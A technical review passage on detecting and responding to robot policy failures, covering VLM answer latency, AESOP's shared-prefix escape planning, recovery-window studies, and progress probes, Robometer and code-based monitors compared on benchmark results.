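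Running a model on the robot avoids network delays, but the hardware is slower. In *Offload or Overload* (2026), a mapping task took 59% longer on a Jetson Thor and 383% longer on a Jetson AGX Orin than on an A100, a data-centre graphics card.

### When a slow verdict is good enough

Sentinel lets the policy keep controlling the robot while the VLM answers a query. STAC continues to check the policy's plans, and Sentinel uses the VLM's verdict whenever it arrives. Agia and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because task-progression failures develop slowly and rarely need urgent action. They queried the VLM only twice per rollout because frequent queries cost money and the scene changes little from one second to the next.

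However, their tests used recorded rollouts and did not include the delay. The first query in Close Box probably came at 11.2 seconds. On a live robot, with GPT-4o's average response time of 14.0 seconds, the answer would have arrived at 25.2 seconds, too late to interrupt the rollout before its 24-second limit. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's average speed, the answer would have arrived about two seconds before the limit.

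Querying more often helps only up to a point. Suppose the monitor sends a query every $I$ seconds, each answer takes $L$ seconds, and the model recognises a failure in the first video that shows it. The delay between the failure and the alarm is then

$$\text{between } L \text{ and } L + I, \quad \text{or } L + \tfrac{I}{2} \text{ on average}.$$

With $L = 14$ and $I = 12$, as in Close Box, the average delay is 20 seconds. Querying every two seconds would lower it to 15 seconds, with about seven queries in progress at any time, but no query rate can bring the delay below $L$.

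In some tasks, even smooth failures cannot wait for the model's answer. A robot that pours coffee beans beside the cup may move smoothly, but the beans will have spilled long before a verdict arrives. A fast robot can also travel far while it waits. In one of AESOP's simulations, the drone averaged about 2.5 metres per second, so it would cover 35 metres in 14 seconds.

### Escape plans that share their first steps

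AESOP uses its motion planner to handle the delay. The planner uses model predictive control. At each time step, it predicts how the robot would respond to different inputs, finds the best plan over a fixed horizon, applies only the first input and then plans again.

AESOP's version computes several plans at once. One leads towards the goal. Each of the others is an escape plan that ends in a recovery region, such as an empty field, where the robot can remain safely. If $u^0_k$ is the input at step $k$ of the main plan and $u^i_k$ the input at step $k$ of escape plan $i$, the plans must satisfy two conditions:

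$$u^i_0 = u^0_0 \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad u^i_k = u^j_k \ \text{ for all } i, j \text{ during the first } K \text{ steps}.$$

Under the first condition, the robot's next movement towards the goal is also the first movement of every escape plan, so that movement cannot cut off any of the escapes. The second condition makes the escape plans identical for $K$ steps, where $K$ is the longest expected wait for an answer, so the robot can begin to escape before it knows which region to head for.

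The planner then works as follows:

1. In normal operation, it chooses a set of recovery regions that the robot can still reach, computes all the plans and carries out the first input of the main plan.
2. When the gate fires, it fixes this set and sends the language model the regions as options.
3. While the robot waits, the planner computes new plans at every step. After $k$ steps, the escape plans have to agree for only $K - k$ more steps and must reach their regions within the time left on the original horizon.
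4. If the model answers that the anomaly is harmless, normal operation resumes. If it picks a region, the robot follows the plan to that region.

The robot tends to slow down because moving at full speed can put some regions out of reach. In one of AESOP's simulations, the horizon was 4 seconds and the assumed wait was 1.5 seconds, which left 2.5 seconds to reach a region after the shared part. The drone could fly at up to 1.5 metres per second in each direction, so it could cover 3.75 metres in that time. Two grassy fields lay near the 8-metre mark, and a rooftop and a car park lay near the 3-metre mark. Ignoring acceleration and the size of the regions, the drone could reach both ends only if it finished the shared part between 4.25 and 6.75 metres. A drone that started near 10 metres and flew on at full speed would soon be unable to reach the fields.

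The planner needs to keep only some of the four regions available. In the simulation, it tried different combinations of two or more regions and chose the one that interfered least with the flight. Without an alarm, the drone still reached its goal with little hindrance.

### What the theorem guarantees

Sinha and colleagues prove that the planner works under four assumptions:

- the model of the robot's motion is accurate;
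- someone has defined the recovery regions in advance, and the robot can stay in each of them indefinitely;
- at the start, at least one escape plan exists;
- the language model always answers within $K$ steps.

The robot then never violates its limits on position, speed and input, and it always has at least one escape plan. If the language model picks one of the regions it was offered, the robot reaches that region within $T + 1$ steps of the alarm, where $T$ is the planning horizon, and stays there.

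The proof reuses old plans. After the robot carries out the first step of an escape plan, the rest of the plan is still valid, and the robot can extend it by staying in the region for one more step. A valid plan therefore always exists at the next step. While the robot waits, the escape plans still agree for the remaining $K - k$ steps, so all the options offered to the model stay open.

In normal operation, the theorem guarantees only one escape plan, which would leave the model no choice of region. Sinha and colleagues found, however, that several regions remained available in their tests. The limits on position also cover only hazards the planner knows about. If the anomaly is an aircraft that the planner doesn't represent, the shared part of the escape plans could lead into it.

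A late answer violates the fourth assumption. After $K$ steps, the escape plans may diverge, and the algorithm has no rule for choosing among them. Sinha and colleagues leave an automatic choice to future work. A simple fix would be to choose a default region in advance and treat a timeout as if the model had picked it. All the offered regions are still reachable at that moment, so the same proof would apply. The robot would occasionally land needlessly when the network is slow.

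A larger $K$ makes late answers rarer but forces the robot to be more cautious. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's response times were roughly normally distributed, a $K$ of about 20 seconds would cover 95% of them. A hovering drone can wait that long, but a vehicle that can't stop would need escape plans that share their first 20 seconds.

The theorem does not protect against a wrong answer from the model. If the model classifies a real hazard as harmless, as GPT-4 did in 11% of the hazardous air taxi scenes, the robot continues into it. If the model selects a field full of people as the landing site, the planner will land there.

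### Simulated emergencies and a real drone

Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 flights in which a hazard appeared at a random moment between 1 and 4 seconds after the start. They counted a flight as a success if the drone reached the region the language model had chosen.

| Planner | Escape plans before the answer | What it does during the wait | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AESOP | Yes, identical during the wait | Keeps all offered regions reachable | 100% |
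| Fallback-safe planner | Yes, but ignores the delay | Continues towards the goal | 23% |
| Naive planner | No | Continues towards the goal | 15% |

The fallback-safe planner comes from the 2023 paper in which Sinha and colleagues bounded the risk of a late alarm. It always keeps escape plans ready, but the regions they lead to can change while the model answers, so the one the model chooses may be out of reach. In one example, the planner had plans to reach the fields when the query was sent. By the time the model chose a field, the drone could reach only the rooftop and the car park, and it crash-landed.

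The 100% result follows from the theorem, because the simulation met its assumptions. It measures the planner, not the language model's judgement, since any region the model picked counted as correct. The simulation assumed a wait of 1.5 seconds, based on another study's figures for conversational queries to GPT-4. Sinha and colleagues measured 18.9 seconds for GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, more than 12 times as long.

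They used a more realistic delay on a real drone with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They timed 500 queries and set $K$ to 4.3 seconds, which was long enough for 95% of them. About one query in twenty would take longer, although none did in the flight tests. The planning horizon was 10 seconds and the top speed was 1 metre per second.

In the flights with the keyboard and the occupied red box, the drone slowed down or pulled back while it waited for the answer. In another test, where other drones occupied both the red and the blue box, it pulled back in the same way and flew to a holding zone. These flights show that the system can run on real hardware, but Sinha and colleagues report no success rate over repeated trials.

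In one flight, the drone jumped upwards slightly before landing on the blue box, partly because the planner's motion model ignored the air cushion that forms under a drone near a surface. The theorem does not cover errors in the motion model. The 2023 planner allows for bounded disturbances, so combining the two designs could handle them.

### Robots without a landing zone

Engineers can mark landing sites in advance for a known delivery route, but not for every place a robot might go. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), from the same group at Stanford, presents FORTRESS, which generates fallback goals and plans paths to them in real time while avoiding areas that it infers to be unsafe. FORTRESS improved safety and planning success in simulation and on a real drone.

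A robot arm can do something simpler and go back the way it came. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang et al., 2026) trains a network to estimate how likely a collision or a dropped object is and how soon it would happen. When the risk is high, the arm returns to a recent safe position and the policy tries again from there. This cut hazardous cases by about 70% across 24 simulated and three real tasks while preserving task success. A two-tier monitor could trigger the same retreat while it waits for the VLM to answer.

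Pausing is even simpler, but it makes rollouts longer. If the gate fires once in 30% of good rollouts and each answer takes 10.9 seconds, the average good rollout takes 3.3 seconds longer, which is 14% of the time limit in Close Box.

*Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026) keeps a robot moving through city streets while it waits for a VLM's answer. A fast planner proposes several paths and stays in control while the VLM takes 1 to 2 seconds to choose among them. The system then combines the VLM's delayed choice with the planner's current scores. In real-world tests, people intervened much less often than when the robot used the planner alone or simply followed the VLM's delayed choices. However, the VLM can only choose among the planner's paths, so it cannot help if they are all bad.

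### Whether an alarm still helps

All these methods assume that the alarm comes while something can still be done. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RESCUE* by replaying failures from the middle. They ran two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated tabletop tasks and saved the complete state at the end of each executed chunk. They then restarted from the saved states many times, with small random changes to the arm's movements.

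In each restart, the policy either simply continued or resumed after a fixed script in which the robot froze, put down anything it seemed to be holding and drew back. A state counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success, based on 4 to 16 restarts, was at least 50%. The study included 1,562 original rollouts, 262 of which failed, and 128,340 restarts.

Whether an alarm comes too late depends on how the robot can respond. On a set of altered tasks, OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of 481 rollouts. Only 14 of these failures contained a state from which the policy could recover by continuing. Adding the recovery script as a second option raised the number to 34. Neither response could rescue the other 32, even from the first saved state. The script did not always do better than continuing. For π0.5, each response alone could rescue 25 of 55 failures. For a deliberately weakened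 OpenVLA-OFT, continuing could rescue 51 of 87 failures and the script 41.

The chance to recover also ended early. For OpenVLA-OFT on the altered tasks, the last recoverable state came at a median of step 44 out of 220 if the policy continued, and at step 64 with the script. If the policy continued, every monitor tested raised more than half of its alarms after the last recoverable state. Alarms at random times also came too late in about 73% of recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures, so this doesn't prove that the monitors were slow. At 20 steps per second, a common setting for this simulator, step 64 comes after 3.2 seconds. A VLM that takes 11 seconds would answer at about the time the rollout ends.

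Even when a rollout is beyond rescue, stopping it early saves time. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared this saving with the cost of false alarms. They set the cost of one reset at 1 and the cost of a typical successful rollout at 0.1. The highest false-alarm rate at which stopping pays off is then

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{d\,c\,(T_f - t_d)}{\Delta + C}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of rollouts that fail, $d$ the detection rate, $c$ the time per step, $T_f$ the length of a failed rollout and $t_d$ the average time of a correct alarm. The numerator is the time saved by stopping failures early. The denominator is the time lost to a false alarm, where $\Delta$ is the reset time minus the execution time saved by stopping, and $C$ is the expected time to complete the task from a fresh start.

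The table applies the formula to a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the gripper has barely moved for some time.

| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that fail | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Failures detected | 88% | 52% |
| Average alarm in a failed rollout | Step 133 of 220 | Step 129 of 220 |
| Highest worthwhile false-alarm rate | 1.0% | 0.45% |
| The same for a perfect, instant detector | 2.8–3.3% | 2.0–2.4% |
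| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.3% | 7.0% |

The robot was therefore less efficient with the monitor than when it was never stopped. None of the monitors tested on these two policies was clearly better than doing nothing, although most scored well on the usual detection measures. Using the recovery script instead of a reset greatly reduced the efficiency lost to each false alarm, but not enough for monitoring to show a benefit. Monitoring did help in some tests with weakened policies, which failed more often.

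These results depend on how much harm failures do. Every failure in the study was a harmless timeout, so stopping early only saved time. If each failure also caused damage that counted as much as one reset in the formula, and a correct alarm prevented that damage, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate for OpenVLA-OFT would rise from 1.0% to about 11%. The same monitor, with its 7.3% false-alarm rate, would then be worth using.

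## Cheaper substitutes for querying a vision-language model

A VLM's answer can arrive too late to help, but the strongest objection to the two-tier design is that the robot may not need a separate VLM. A VLA is built on a VLM and processes the camera images and the instruction to choose its actions, so its activations may already contain the assessment of progress that Sentinel gets from a second model. If a simple calculation can extract that assessment, a monitor can check progress at every policy step with almost no extra computation.

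Two other substitutes still use an outside model but need less computation. One uses a smaller VLM that outputs a progress estimate instead of text. The other has a VLM write a checking program in advance.

### Reading progress from the policy's activations

Bhardwaj and colleagues call their monitor a progress probe. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's activations, with weights chosen so that the sum predicts some quantity, in this case the share of the task that remains. The monitor works in five steps:

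1. Run the VLA on successful demonstrations and store the activations of one layer at each time step, averaged over all tokens.
2. Label each time step $t$ with the share of the demonstration still to come, $\zeta_t = 1 - t/T$, where $T$ is the demonstration's length. A program can do this without human labelling.
3. Use linear regression to find the weights that best predict these labels from the activations.
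4. During a rollout, use the probe to estimate the remaining share, $\hat\zeta_t$, and subtract the share that normally remains at that time. If $\mu$ is the average length of a successful demonstration, the score is
$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right).$$
5. Raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

A positive score means that the robot is behind schedule. Being ahead of schedule gives a negative score and never triggers an alarm.

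Suppose successful demonstrations average 100 steps and the threshold is 0.25. In one rollout, the arms stall after 25 steps, with three quarters of the task remaining. In another, the robot does everything correctly but takes 150 steps. The table assumes a perfectly accurate probe.

| Step | Normally remaining | Stalled: remaining | Stalled: score | Slow: remaining | Slow: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
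| 25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 60 | 0.40 | 0.75 | **0.35** | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 0.75 | **0.55** | 0.47 | **0.27** |

The stalled rollout triggers an alarm just after step 50, about 25 steps after the stall. The slow rollout triggers one just after step 75, halfway through a task that the robot would have completed. A slow rollout's score reaches $T/\mu - 1$ by the end, so any success that takes more than 25% longer than average causes a false alarm, even with a better probe. A threshold of 0.5 would avoid the false alarm on the 150-step rollout but double the delay in detecting a stall.

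Sentinel's VLM can also judge by the clock, as Agia observes, but a time limit is usually more lenient than the average duration.

### A smaller model that estimates progress from video

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) is a VLM with 4 billion parameters, trained to estimate progress from outside the policy. For each video frame, it outputs the share of the task completed and the probability that the robot has succeeded.

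Successful demonstrations provide progress labels in the same way as for the probe, but failed attempts don't, because nobody knows how far along the robot was at each moment. Liang and colleagues therefore also trained the model to choose which of two videos better carries out an instruction. Some pairs combined a success with a failure, and others included a video partly played backwards to represent progress being undone. In the rest, one video showed a different task and its target progress was zero throughout, which teaches the model to give no credit for doing the wrong task well. The training data contain more than a million attempts by 21 types of robot.

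Liang and colleagues tested Robometer without further training on 100 rollouts of a real arm, 70 of which failed. Half of the failures were irreversible, such as drops and spills, and half were stalls or unfinished attempts. Robometer's average F1 score over seven tasks was 0.81, compared with 0.33 for GPT-5-mini and 0.48 for a method based on the policy's uncertainty about its actions. Monitors that flagged nearly everything scored poorly, including VLAC, an earlier progress model, which scored 0.16.

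However, Liang and colleagues note that Robometer, which is camera-based, cannot detect contact forces or an unstable grasp until the effects become visible. They add that it may lose track of key events in very long tasks because it uses only a sample of the frames.

### How the probe compares

In simulation, Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the monitors on the same 600 π0.5 rollouts they used to test STAC. The probe used 300 successful demonstrations, some of them to set its threshold. SAFE and the fine-tuned Robometer also used 300 failed rollouts.

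| Monitor | Failed rollouts from this robot | AUROC, whole rollouts | AUROC, single time steps | Failures caught at 5% false alarms | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | None | 0.909 | 0.788 | 64% | 0.026 ms |
| SAFE-MLP | 300 | 0.930 | 0.894 | 77% | 0.12 ms |
| SAFE-LSTM | 300 | 0.923 | 0.851 | 72% | 0.18 ms |
| Robometer, untuned | None | 0.779 | 0.666 | 33% | 550 ms |
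| Robometer, fine-tuned | 300 | 0.922 | 0.830 | 72% | 550 ms |

The paper's introduction reports an AUROC of 0.788 for the probe and describes the probe as matching or exceeding SAFE and Robometer. That figure is for single time steps, where the probe beats only the untuned Robometer. On whole rollouts, the probe is nearly level with the best monitors. It also performs well on tasks left out of its training, with a whole-rollout AUROC of 0.900, about the same as SAFE-MLP's. Its main advantage in simulation is that it needs no failed rollouts.

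At a 5% false-alarm rate, the probe had caught only 19% of failures by the halfway point of the rollout, compared with 37% for SAFE-LSTM and 34% for the fine-tuned Robometer.

Part of the score is simply a clock, because $t/\mu$ grows whatever the probe estimates. If failed rollouts last longer than successful ones, this alone would help to separate them. But the clock cannot explain the whole result. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the activations of other models, and the AUROC ranged from 0.61 for the untuned Robometer to 0.93 for π0.5. (The 0.93 is slightly above the 0.909 in their main results, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

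A probe on PaliGemma, the general-purpose VLM that π0.5 is built on, reached 0.88. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that training on robot actions improves the signal. The result also suggests that a 3-billion-parameter model running beside the policy can provide most of the signal without access to the policy.

The results on a real arm are harder to interpret. Over 20 rollouts of each of the six real tasks, Bhardwaj and colleagues report that the probe has the highest average AUROC of any monitor on single time steps, at 0.78, but its six task values average only 0.72. Other averages in the table also differ from the means of their task values, perhaps because the team pooled the time steps from all tasks. If the task values are simply averaged, a novelty score based on the policy's activations is highest at 0.76, and the fine-tuned Robometer scores 0.70.

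The coffee-bean pouring task accounts for much of the confusion. The probe scored 0.26 on it, far worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans barely change the image, so the activations may not change much either. But when they left the task out of training, the probe scored 0.84 on it. Such a large difference suggests that 20 rollouts are too few to judge a monitor on one task. Across all left-out tasks, the published averages do match the task values, and the probe scored 0.81, against 0.69 for the next best monitor.

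The paper also describes the probe as 5 to 20,000 times faster than a monitor based on an external foundation model. The upper figure matches the comparison with Robometer (550 ms is about 21,000 times 0.026 ms), but the lower figure matches the comparison with SAFE-MLP, which is not an external model.

The speed gain over SAFE has no practical value when a VLA takes about 50 ms to plan its next chunk. The gain over Robometer matters more, but Robometer could still check progress almost twice a second, whereas a large cloud model may take 11 seconds to answer. A team without access to the policy's activations could therefore avoid most of the delay by using Robometer.

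*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared an internal detector with a general-purpose VLM. The detector is a small recurrent network trained on successful and failed rollouts. On OpenVLA in simulation, it reached a balanced accuracy of 84%, compared with 71% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. It took 0.001 seconds per step, while Qwen3-VL took 2.3 seconds.

The comparison favours the internal detector, which had a conformal threshold. The VLM classified every frame, and a single "failure" label flagged the whole rollout as a failure, so its false alarms could accumulate. A vote over several frames might have narrowed the gap.

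### Having a model write the check in advance

Another way to avoid repeated queries is to ask a VLM what to check instead of asking it to do the checking. In the system that Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Code-as-Monitor*, built, GPT-4o writes a short program for each step of a task:

1. GPT-4o chooses the next step and lists conditions that must hold during it or at its end. For example, while the robot carries a pan of bread to the stove, the pan must stay level and the bread must stay in it.
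2. A segmentation model finds the relevant objects or parts in images from two depth cameras and reduces them to a few points, lines or surfaces in three dimensions.
3. GPT-4o receives the marked images and writes code that tests the conditions with simple geometry. The pan counts as level if its surface is within, say, 15 degrees of horizontal.
4. A tracking model follows the points while the robot moves, and the code runs continuously. If a condition fails, the robot stops and GPT-4o plans again, using the reason that the code returned.

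The slow model call happens before the robot moves, so it doesn't slow the monitor's response. The code can also detect a tilting pan before the bread falls out.

The table shows success rates in tests where the researchers disturbed the robot or the task required it to stop at the right moment. DoReMi is an earlier monitor that repeatedly queries a VLM about the current image.

| Task | No monitor | DoReMi | Code-as-Monitor |
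|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks, 30% chance of a drop at each step | 22% | 77% | 88% |
| Stack blocks, placement off by up to 3 cm | 15% | 40% | 63% |
| Sweep half of the blocks, give or take 10%, into an area | 0% | 17% | 75% |
| Pour tea, with the teapot tilted by force | 17% | 0% | 37% |
| Pick up and place objects that a person moves or removes (real robot) | 0% | 74% | 95% |

Code did best on tasks that depended on counting or measuring. DoReMi failed every tea-pouring attempt because it could not estimate the teapot's angle from one image. Code-as-Monitor still needed GPT-4o regularly, but it used about half as many tokens as DoReMi in two simulated tasks.

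These success rates are for a whole system that detects problems and replans. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often the code missed a failure or raised a false alarm, arguing that such rates don't apply to code that runs continuously. Rates per rollout would still apply, and a team could control them. Because the code computes a number, such as the pan's angle, the team could record the largest angle in each successful rollout and use conformal calibration to set the limit instead of accepting the one GPT-4o chose.

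The method also requires a task with explicit steps and objects that the cameras can track. With one camera view instead of two, the success rate in a book-shelving task fell from 65% to 40%. If GPT-4o writes the wrong condition, the code will enforce it throughout the step.

### A good ranking with too many alarms

An internal signal can have a high AUROC and still not be usable. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) blocked part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which cut its success rate in simulation from 57% to 17%. They then trained a linear probe to recognise the last steps before a failure, and it reached an AUROC of 0.972.

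With an alarm threshold set, the same probe raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per clean episode (one with an unaltered image). If the warnings fell at random, only about 4% of clean episodes would have none. Some of the warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 clean episodes.

The gap comes from how the AUROC was computed and how the threshold was set. The AUROC compares moments within failed rollouts, so it measures whether the probe can tell late steps from early ones, not failing rollouts from successful ones. The threshold was the 95th percentile of scores at single time steps. Warnings were active in only 2.6% of steps, but they came in many short bursts. A threshold based on each successful rollout's highest score would limit the false alarms but catch fewer failures.

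Even the AUROC is probably too high. The training and test episodes shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. The score also fell to 0.689 when Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of blocking it. They present the result as separation in retrospect rather than prediction.

### When the policy misreads the instruction

The most serious objection to a progress probe is that an internal monitor may inherit the policy's mistakes, which also applies to Sentinel-VLA's built-in trigger. Suppose the instruction is to put the red cup in the bin, but the policy goes for the blue one. If it moves smoothly and at the usual speed, its activations may look like those of a normal rollout, and the estimated remaining share would then fall as usual. The activations also contain information about the instruction, so a mismatch might leave a trace, but a probe trained only on successes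 has had no examples of mismatches to learn from.

*Body and Soul* (2026) estimates that 43% of VLA failures in its tests involved a wrong decision, including 24% in which the robot chose the wrong target. Most of the others were physical errors such as missed grasps.

More detailed access to the activations doesn't remove the problem. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) splits a VLA's activations into features with names such as "gripper closing next". Its monitor reached an AUROC of 0.991 on π0.5 in simulation and can report, for example, that the policy decided to close the gripper before reaching the bowl. This helps explain a failure in terms of the policy's internal state, but when the policy has the wrong goal, the monitor needs an independent reading of the instruction.

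*OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a language model to extract the objects named in the instruction. The monitor measures how much of the policy's visual attention falls on those objects, on other objects and on the gripper, and compares this pattern over time with that of a successful rollout. The comparison can stretch or compress time, so spending longer on one phase adds little to the measured difference. This makes the monitor more tolerant of slow rollouts than the progress probe is.

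On reworded instructions for ten simulated tasks, the attention monitor stopped 87% to 100% of failures, depending on the VLA, and wrongly stopped 3% to 5% of successful runs. A consistency score like STAC caught 9 of 11 π0.5 failures in these tests, although STAC was no better than guessing on π0.5 in the tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues. In most of the failures that the attention monitor missed, the policy attended to the right object but failed to grasp or place it properly.

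Darwish and colleagues also wrote 87 new instructions by recombining familiar actions and objects. Four VLAs followed none of them, although 24 were feasible. In 43 cases, OpenVLA carried out or attempted a task from its training instead. The monitor rejected all 87 OpenVLA rollouts. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because no rollout succeeded, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would have done equally well.

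An outside observer is therefore most clearly needed when the policy smoothly pursues the wrong goal, or when a failure, such as a small spill, leaves the policy's activations almost unchanged. The observer does not have to be a large VLM. Robometer's training on mismatched instructions targets the first kind of failure, and a program like those in Code-as-Monitor could check which object the gripper is holding.

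None of these studies tests the claim directly. Bhardwaj and colleagues do not separate misread instructions from other failures, and Darwish and colleagues do not compare their monitor with a VLM. A direct test would run a probe and an outside model on the same rollouts, including smooth executions of the wrong task and successful executions of equally unfamiliar instructions. The outside model might not outperform the probe, since general-purpose VLMs did no better than guessing in the RC-NF test when a robot carried a book to the wrong compartment.
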